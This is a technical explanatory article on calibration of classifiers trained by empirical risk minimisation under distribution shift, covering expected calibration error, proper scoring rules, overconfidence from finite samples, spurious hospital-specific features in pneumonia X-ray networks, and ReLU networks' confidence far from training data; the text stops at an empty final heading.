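# Calibration under distribution shift in models trained by empirical risk minimisation

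## Calibration, empirical risk minimisation and distribution shift

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each patient in a group an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80% of them should have pneumonia. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so a model that is calibrated on one population can be miscalibrated on another. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

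Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested each network on the other institution's images. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. One summary of calibration is the slope of observed frequency against predicted probability, which is 1 for a calibrated model. When the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH images, the slope was 0.047, so the frequency of pneumonia hardly rose as the predicted probability increased. When the NIH network was tested on Mount Sinai images, the slope was 10.4. The Mount Sinai network's ability to rank patients suffered much less, so a hospital that checked only the ranking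 would have missed most of the problem. The probability that the network scored a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (the area under the curve, or AUC) fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images.

### Training by average loss

Zech and colleagues trained their networks in the usual way, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

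$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as an X-ray, $y_i$ is its label, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of models to choose from. The average loss over the sample, called the "empirical risk", estimates the expected loss on the distribution that produced the sample. The formula has no term for where an example came from. If a team pools images from two hospitals, each image has equal weight, so a hospital with three times as many images as the other has three times the total weight.

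### Confidence, calibration and its usual measure

For a label with $K$ possible values, a classifier outputs $K$ probabilities that add up to one. The answer with the largest probability is its prediction $\hat Y$, and that largest probability is its confidence $\hat P$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1],$$

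so that of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident. If 90 are right, it is underconfident.

This condition concerns only the model's top answer. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Classifier Calibration*, that it is weaker than requiring every probability in the output to match its frequency. Suppose a model answers "ill" for 100 patients and "healthy" for 100 others, always with confidence 0.8, and gets 70 of the "ill" answers and 90 of the "healthy" answers right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, yet a patient it calls ill has only a 70% chance of being ill. The model is overconfident when it answers "ill" and underconfident when it answers "healthy", and these errors cancel in the average. Errors can cancel between hospitals in the same way.

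Test sets are finite and confidence varies continuously, so nobody can check the condition at each value of $p$. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

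$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Here is the sum for 100 predictions, with made-up counts.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

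The ECE is 0.020 + 0.030 + 0.075 = 0.125. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the higher bins, but the ECE does not show this difference because its formula uses absolute values.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lower bins gives a single bin of 50 predictions with mean confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.70, and the ECE drops to 0.085, though no prediction has changed. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE. With one prediction per bin, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences all lie near 0.8 gets an ECE of about 0.32 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Silva Filho and colleagues call the choice of ten equal bins "somewhat arbitrary", and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that binning can make the measure sensitive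 to small test sets. ECE figures from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and sample sizes are similar.

### Proper scores and sharpness

Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, because they grade every prediction individually. Let $s_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$, and let $y_j$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{log loss}=-\sum_{j}y_j\log s_j,\qquad \text{Brier score}=\sum_{j}(s_j-y_j)^2$$

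Log loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is zero, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score, by contrast, never exceeds 2. For two classes, many people report half of it, $(s-y)^2$, where $s$ is the probability of the positive class.

Both are proper scoring rules. With a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities; with a strictly proper rule, as these two are, no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the definition for scores that the forecaster wants to maximise, and for a loss one reverses the sign. The algebra is short for the halved Brier score. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast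 is $s$, the expected score is

$$q(1-s)^2+(1-q)s^2=(s-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $s=q$. The absolute error $|s-y|$ lacks this property. Its expected value, $q(1-s)+(1-q)s$, is a straight line in $s$, and for $q=0.8$ the line is lowest at $s=1$. A model trained on absolute error would learn to report certainty about an event that fails to happen one time in five.

Calibration is easy to achieve without sharpness. In a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, a model that ignores the scans and gives everybody a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but no doctor could use it to decide whom to treat. A second model gives half the patients 55% and the other half 5%, which are the true frequencies in those halves. Both models have an ECE of zero. The halved Brier score is 0.21 for the constant model and 0.15 for the two-level model, and the log losses are 0.61 and 0.44. The two-level model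 is sharper, meaning that its predictions move further from the base rate. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They add that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, while calibration also involves the outcomes. A new hospital can therefore measure a model's sharpness on the first day, but must wait for diagnoses to measure its calibration.

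A proper score measures both. Silva Filho and colleagues split its expected value into a calibration loss, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, which would remain if we replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency. If we score the event "the answer is right" for the hundred predictions in the table, and assume that every confidence equals the mean of its bin, the halved Brier score is 0.201, of which 0.016 is calibration loss and 0.185 is refinement loss.

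ECE does not come from any such split. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that it is not a proper score and that trivial solutions, such as always predicting the base rate, can achieve the optimal value. Selecting models by ECE alone would favour the constant 30% prediction over a far more useful model with an ECE of 0.02.

### Kinds of shift

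A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels between training and use. Its effect on a model's probabilities depends on which part of the distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients, while the probability of disease given a particular scan stays the same. A model that gives the right probability for every input remains calibrated, but one that is right only on average over a group of inputs may not, because the make-up of the group can change.

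The label frequencies $P(Y)$ can also change while each disease looks the same, so that $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 81% at Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, but 9% at NIH's prevalence of 1.2%. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can use the same rule to correct the probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues express this correction as a change of threshold. A model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then used where positives are four times as common as negatives, should predict "positive" from 0.2 upwards instead of 0.5.

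A feature's relation to the label can change too. A mark on the film may be associated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, and then $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between them. Differences in labelling practice have the same effect. Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai images with software that counted a case as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned the disease as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the one behind the NIH labels. Two identical images could therefore carry different labels, and some of the miscalibration between the two institutions may come from the difference in labelling rules.

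In practice these changes occur together. In the chest X-ray comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, the scanner, the prevalence and the population all change. The resulting calibration error can be large. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that networks trained on ImageNet photographs reach an ECE above 55% on sketches before any recalibration.

Some inputs belong to none of a model's classes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a page with an insect splattered across it. The probabilities of the ten digits must still add up to one, so the program cannot output "none of the above".

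Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so it applies wherever one of the available answers is correct. This is true under covariate shift, new label frequencies and a changed relation between feature and label, so a tester can collect labels in the new setting and compute the ECE there. The splattered bug has no correct digit, so there is no accuracy for the confidence to match. Counting every answer as wrong does not help, because the matching confidence would be zero, and the largest of ten probabilities cannot fall below 0.1. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues report only how confident the predictions are and how widely they spread over the classes. One can reasonably ask a model for low confidence or no answer on these inputs.

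### Environments and spurious features

An environment, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use lung cancer as an example in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. Smoking contributes to cancer, and some infections that appear on a chest X-ray are symptoms of it. The number of smokers may vary between hospitals, but the effect of smoking on cancer and the way cancer appears on an X-ray do not. The link between technicians' marks on the X-rays and cancer does vary, because it depends on local habits. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if the relation changes. A spurious feature can still predict the label very well in the hospital where the model learned it.

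For the formal version, let $E$ be the environment and let $\Phi(X)$ be a representation of the input, meaning any quantity computed from it: one feature, the activations inside a network, or the network's final output. Wald and colleagues define $\Phi(X)$ as containing a spurious correlation if

$$Y\not\perp\!\!\!\perp E\mid\Phi(X),$$

that is, if the label still depends on the environment once the representation is known. Someone who had $\Phi(X)$ in hand would still learn something about the patient's illness from the name of the hospital. Take the model's output as the representation, and consider all patients with an output of 0.9. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the output fails the test. With equal numbers of such patients from both hospitals, the same output is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data.

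The definition counts more features as spurious than everyday usage would. The shadow on the lung counts as spurious between Mount Sinai and NIH, because the difference in prevalence alone moves the probability of disease given the shadow from 81% to 9%. Wald and colleagues limit this by assuming that the environment does not act directly on the label. In the classification setting for which they prove their result, the label is also equally frequent in every environment.

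The images contained many spurious features that the pneumonia networks could use. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place on the patient indicated the hospital, but in the NIH images that the team examined, most regions of the image were each sufficient to identify it.

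The team then tested whether a pneumonia network would use such cues. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall prevalence at 5%, and varied how the cases were divided between the two. With 5% prevalence at each hospital, the network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana University's patient network, which had supplied no training data. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set contained 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The gain at the training hospitals is large, however, and most likely arose because the network recognised which hospital an image came from. ERM does not discourage this, because a network that recognises the hospital can lower its average loss on the pooled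 images without detecting signs of pneumonia any better.

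## Why minimising training loss calibrates a model on its training distribution only

Log loss is strictly proper, so training on it moves a model's outputs towards the true probabilities. How much it moves them depends on how often each kind of input occurs in training, and it has no direct effect on the outputs for kinds of input that never occur.

### Splitting the expected loss

Take a label with two values. Let $q(x)$ be the true probability of a positive label for input $x$, and $f(x)$ the model's probability. The expected log loss at $x$ is

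$$-q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f)=H(q)+D(q\,\|\,f),$$

where

$$H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),\qquad D(q\,\|\,f)=q\log\frac{q}{f}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-f}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty that remains even given the true probability. No model can reduce it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probability, which is zero if $f=q$ and positive otherwise. If $q=0.8$ and the model outputs 0.95, the loss is 0.64, of which 0.50 is entropy and 0.14 is divergence.

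Averaging over the training distribution gives the quantity that ERM estimates:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f)=\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,H(q(x))+\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,D\big(q(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

Only the second sum depends on the model. It reaches its minimum of zero when $f(x)=q(x)$ for every input that has positive probability in training. Such a model is calibrated on the training distribution, because each input with an output of 0.8 has a true probability of 0.8.

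This result holds only on the training distribution because the training loss weights the error at each input by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$. Suppose the error above (0.95 instead of 0.8) affects one kind of scan, which makes up a thousandth of the training data. It adds 0.00014 to the training loss, so correcting it barely reduces the loss. At a clinic where half of the scans are of this kind, the same error adds 0.07. If the training data contain no scans of children, the weight for children is zero, and the training loss is the same whether the model gives them 0.5 or 0.999. The architecture and the training algorithm then determine the output, which is often highly confident far from the training data.

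### Exact probabilities and averages

Very different inputs can receive the same score. For any model, the observed frequency of positives at a score $s$ is the average true probability of the inputs that receive it:

$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=s)=\mathbb E\big[q(X)\mid f(X)=s\big].$$

Under covariate shift, the label probability given the input, $q$, stays fixed, but the mix of inputs that receive each score can change. This does not affect calibration if the model equals $q$ on every input, including those absent from the training distribution, but minimising training loss cannot guarantee that.

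A model can also be calibrated on the training distribution even if its predicted probability is wrong for every input. For example, a score of 0.8 might cover two equally large groups of patients with true disease rates of 0.95 and 0.65. The average rate is 0.8, so the score is calibrated. At a new hospital, 10% of the patients with this score are in the first group and 90% are in the second. The true rate is now 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, so the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points, although the model and the disease rate within each group are unchanged. With the proportions reversed, the true rate is 0.92 and the model is underconfident.

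The divergence for these patients splits further, into the calibration loss and a loss from giving one score to patients with different risks.

| Share of first and second group | True rate at score 0.8 | Log loss | Entropy | Calibration loss | Loss from merging the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.603 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
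| 90% and 10% | 0.92 | 0.334 | 0.243 | 0.055 | 0.035 |

The parts add up to the log loss, apart from rounding. In the last row, the log loss is much lower than in training even though calibration is worse, because the new patients are easier to predict and the fall in entropy outweighs the rise in calibration loss. A hospital that monitored only the average loss would conclude that the model had improved.

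*Expectation Consistency Loss* shows that, under covariate shift, the outcome frequency at each score stays the same exactly when the average true probability among the inputs with that score is the same in both settings. This is a weaker requirement than an unchanged input distribution. The paper gives an example in which the inputs follow a bell curve centred at −0.5 in the first setting and at 0.5 in the second. For inputs between −2 and 2, the score is $1-x^2/4$ and the true probability is $1-|x|/2$. A score of 0.75 therefore covers the inputs −1 and 1, which both have a true probability of 0.5, so changing their proportions doesn't change the outcome frequency at that score. The model is overconfident there by 0.25 in both settings.

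### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

In practice, training cannot reach the ideal minimiser, because the set of models $\mathcal F$ is limited and may not contain $q$. The best model in a limited set can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for logistic regression, which computes a probability by applying $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ to a weighted sum of the features.

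One example has a single feature and two equally common classes. Negatives are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and positives between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit these three flat steps with a smooth curve. The curve with the lowest expected log loss is approximately $\sigma(1.45x)$, which rises from 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle region. The true probability is 0.5 where this curve predicts 0.7, and 1 where it predicts 0.9. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve.

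A simple correction would help here. Replacing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 by 0.5, and the outputs on either side by 0 and 1, lowers the loss to 0.35. Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,f(X)\big)\le\mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,\kappa(f(X))\big)$$

for every function $\kappa$ that maps probabilities to probabilities. In words, no adjustment that uses only the model's output can lower the expected loss.

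A model is calibrated if, for each output $v$, the inputs that receive it have a positive rate of $v$. A proper loss on those inputs is lowest when the output equals their positive rate, so replacing each output of a miscalibrated model with the positive rate observed at that output lowers the loss.

The condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. The score of 0.8 for the two equal groups satisfies it, because lowering the loss would require knowing which group a patient belongs to, and the score does not contain that information. The condition fails at the new hospital, where changing 0.8 to 0.68 lowers the log loss by 0.040, the calibration loss in the table. The expectation in the condition is over a particular distribution, so meeting the condition on the training distribution does not guarantee meeting it on another.

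Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, and Błasiok and colleagues prove a version for that case. They allow only gradual adjustments: the amount added to an output may change no faster than the output itself. For squared loss, let $\mathrm{pGap}$ be the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins:

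$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\big],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their argument. The two quantities bound each other:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\le \mathrm{pGap}(f)\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

If no gradual adjustment can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for log loss when the adjustment is applied to the logit, the number a network computes before converting it to a probability.

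Whether a training method meets the condition depends on the models it can choose from. A decision tree can make any adjustment by changing the probabilities at its leaves. A deep network can approximate a gradual adjustment with a few extra layers, but logistic regression lacks this flexibility. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-trained network is likely to have made the easy adjustments already. They prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises loss plus a penalty for complexity. They offer it only as a conjecture for ordinary network training, and call part of it "informal and speculative".

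### Overconfidence from finite samples

The results so far concern the expected loss on the training distribution, but ERM minimises the average loss over a sample. In a sample of X-rays, each image usually occurs once, with one label. The frequency of that label for that image is then 1, even if its true probability is 0.8. The entropy term in the decomposition is therefore zero on the sample, and the minimiser gives every observed label a probability of 1. A model flexible enough to do this becomes overconfident even without distribution shift.

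Suppose the training data for a logistic regression are separable, meaning that some weight vector $w$ puts every example on the correct side of the boundary. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is $w\cdot x$ for a positive example and $-w\cdot x$ for a negative one. Every $m$ is greater than zero, so doubling $w$ doubles every $m$ and lowers the loss on every example.

| $m$ | Confidence | Log loss if the answer is right | Log loss if the answer is wrong |
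|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

On the training set only the third column matters, and it keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite $w$ minimises the training loss. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) notes that in this case the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, so the outputs approach 0 or 1. On new data the model gets some answers wrong, and the last column applies to those.

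Separable data are common when a model has more parameters than examples, and many researchers had blamed overconfidence on this excess of parameters. Bai and colleagues show that overconfidence also occurs with far more examples than parameters. They study logistic regression under favourable conditions: the inputs are Gaussian, the labels follow a logistic model with weights $w_\star$, and there is no regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small). When the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $d/n$ fixed at a small value, the true frequency at every predicted probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1 is lower than $p$ by about $C_p\,d/n$, where $C_p$ is a positive constant.

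The error has two sources, which appear in their formula for the true frequency at prediction $p$:

$$\mathbb E_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\cdot\sigma^{-1}(p)+\sin\theta\,\|w_\star\|\,Z\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat w$ is the fitted weight vector, $\theta$ is its angle to $w_\star$, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If $\hat w$ is too long, it exaggerates the logits, and if it points in a slightly wrong direction, it mixes in irrelevant variation. For example, if $w_\star$ has length 1, $\hat w$ has length 1.2, and $\cos\theta=0.9$, then about 73% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 0.80 are positive.

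Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fitted models were overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. Models trained on 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 3,072 features each, were also overconfident, so the effect does not seem to depend on Gaussian inputs.

However, ERM does not always produce overconfidence. Bai and colleagues constructed another model that replaces $\sigma$ with a different curve and is slightly underconfident for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Regularisation generally reduces the overconfidence of logistic regression if it shortens $\hat w$ without turning it too far from the right direction. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence occur about equally often.

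### From the networks of 2017 to newer models

Guo and colleagues made this kind of overconfidence widely known in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be less well calibrated, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a form of regularisation. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the causes.

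Their training curves fit the account above, though. Once a network classifies nearly all training images correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network classified more images correctly, but its confidence became a less accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Selecting the final network by accuracy would therefore have favoured the more overconfident version.

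Those networks passed over small datasets many times, so their training loss became a poor guide to their test loss. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the two losses nearly coincide in models trained on massive datasets, so once no easy adjustment would lower the training loss, none would lower the test loss either. This would explain why such models are well calibrated on the training distribution.

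The evidence from newer image classifiers is more mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the newer models tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Dividing ConvNeXt's logits by a single fitted number (temperature scaling) cut its ECE to 0.016. By the condition of Błasiok and colleagues, ConvNeXt's training had therefore failed to make an easy adjustment.

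Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but do not separate their effects. Augmentation and regularisation both make the training objective differ from log loss on ordinary images, so underconfidence is a plausible result.

Underconfidence can also make a shift look harmless. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection gathered by the same procedure as ImageNet, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups. In the newer models, this offset part of their initial underconfidence, so their lower ECE is not evidence that they adjusted to the shift. The pattern also disappeared when the team adapted some of these models to skin images and tested them under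 artificial corruptions. Higher error again went with higher ECE, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The team concludes that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the models' designs.

Networks trained from scratch on small datasets still behave much like those of 2017. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with ordinary log loss. On test images from the same distribution, it was 65% accurate and had a log loss of 2.98. Temperature scaling reduced the loss to 1.78 without changing any of the network's answers, which shows that much of the original loss came from badly scaled confidence. On corrupted versions of the images, the network without temperature scaling was 46% accurate and had a log loss of 5.70, which is worse than the 4.61 it would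 have scored by giving each of the hundred classes a probability of 1%.

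## Confidence on inputs far from the training data

Two results about a network's outputs on inputs unlike its training data appear to conflict, but they concern different kinds of distance from that data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a common type of network approaches 1 as an input is multiplied by an ever larger number. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions usually drift towards a cautious constant as the content of an image or a text becomes less familiar while its values stay in their usual range.

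### Scaling an input up

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,t)$, which equals $t$ when the unit is active ($t>0$) and zero otherwise. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with affine maps (weighted sums plus a constant). Inputs that activate the same units form a convex region, where the whole network reduces to one affine function with logits $f(x)=Vx+a$. Each region has its own $V$ and $a$, and the number of regions is finite because each hidden unit is either active or inactive.

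Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so the ray crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one. There, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit rises fastest. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives this class

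$$P(k^*\mid \alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\big(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_l)\cdot x+a_l-a_{k^*}\big)}.$$

Each $(v_{k^*}-v_l)\cdot x$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows in $V$. If two classes had the same row, the difference between their logits would stay constant along the ray and the confidence could settle below 1. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds only for almost every $x$ because in a few directions the logits of two classes tie for the fastest rise.

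A network with one input and two ReLU units can compute the logit $2x=2\max(0,x)-2\max(0,-x)$. It assigns the positive class a probability of 0.88 at $x=1$. At $x=10$, the probability is within about two parts in a billion of 1, even if no training example had $x$ above 3.

| $x$ | Logit $2x$ | Logit $2x$ at temperature 4 | Radial basis functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.877 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.676 |
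| 3 | 0.998 | 0.818 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The third column shows why temperature scaling does not solve the problem. Dividing the logit by four means the input has to be four times as large to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as the input grows. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not catch these cases either. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network or its training has to change, and they propose training the network to have low confidence on noise images.

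The last column comes from a different type of model. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

The column uses training points at 1 and −1, with a difference of $2e^{-(x-1)^2}-2e^{-(x+1)^2}$ between the two logits. Far from both points, each exponential is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and so are the class probabilities. Hein and colleagues also state how far is far enough. With $K$ classes, every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

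$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ measures how much the weights $\alpha_{kl}$ differ between classes. For two classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=10$, a distance of 2.5 keeps both probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of ReLU networks, and classifiers in general need not have it.

### Which inputs can grow without limit

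The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size. A pixel has a value between 0 and 1, so the ray soon reaches values that no image can have, possibly before the confidence is close to 1. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out high confidence on images.

Hein and colleagues tested the scaling argument on images of random noise. They multiplied each image by the smallest number that gave 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN's house numbers. After they clipped the results to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% of the images for each network still received more than 95% confidence. Many valid images therefore receive unjustified confidence, although ordinary photographs may never resemble them.

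The theorem applies more directly to some other kinds of data, such as tables of medical records, where a single value can be extreme while the rest of the record looks normal. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, under mild conditions on the network, a ReLU classifier's prediction converges to a fixed limit as one feature grows without bound, so its uncertainty levels off. Their result also covers ensembles, which average several networks. If four of five networks tend to a probability of 1 for some class and the fifth tends to 0, the average tends to 0.8 as the value grows.

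Time is another input with no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's future disease score from a brain scan and the time elapsed. The theorem describes predictions as time goes to infinity, but in tests on synthetic and real data, they had already reached their limiting distribution a few years beyond the time points supplied to the model.

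### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. They compared each network's predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the average training loss when the input is ignored:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f,y_i).$$

For log loss, the optimal constant prediction is the list of class frequencies in the training data. In a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, it is a forecast of 30%. For squared error, it is the average label. A network can also predict the mean and spread of a bell curve and train on the likelihood of the labels under that curve (Gaussian log loss). The optimal constant is then a curve centred on the average label, with a spread that matches the variation among all the labels.

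The hypothesis is that predictions move closer to this constant as inputs become less like the training data. The team tested it on eight datasets with these three losses. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur. Others were already present in the data: sketches instead of photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and Amazon reviews by new customers.

To measure the size of a shift, the team trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the new inputs being new. A score of 0.5 means it cannot separate the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The team measured the distance between a prediction and the constant by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss and Gaussian log loss, and by the squared difference for squared error. For all three losses, the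 distance generally fell as the score rose.

Networks that predicted a bell curve gave a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs, which cannot be explained by the simpler idea that such inputs make every output smaller. That idea could explain the behaviour of classifiers when all classes are equally common, because small logits give nearly equal class probabilities, which are also the optimal constant prediction in that case.

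Kang and colleagues discuss limits of these measures. The classifier's score measures how easily the new inputs can be told apart from the training inputs, which may have little to do with how hard they are for the network. If the new set contained only training images of one type, the score would be high even though the network could handle every image. The average distance to the constant can be compared only between sets with similar label frequencies.

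The evidence is weakest for text and for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the only transformer was DistilBERT, a small language model trained on those reviews. To strengthen the shift, the team kept only the new reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even without a shift, so this selection alone may have produced part of the drift.

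### Why the constant takes over

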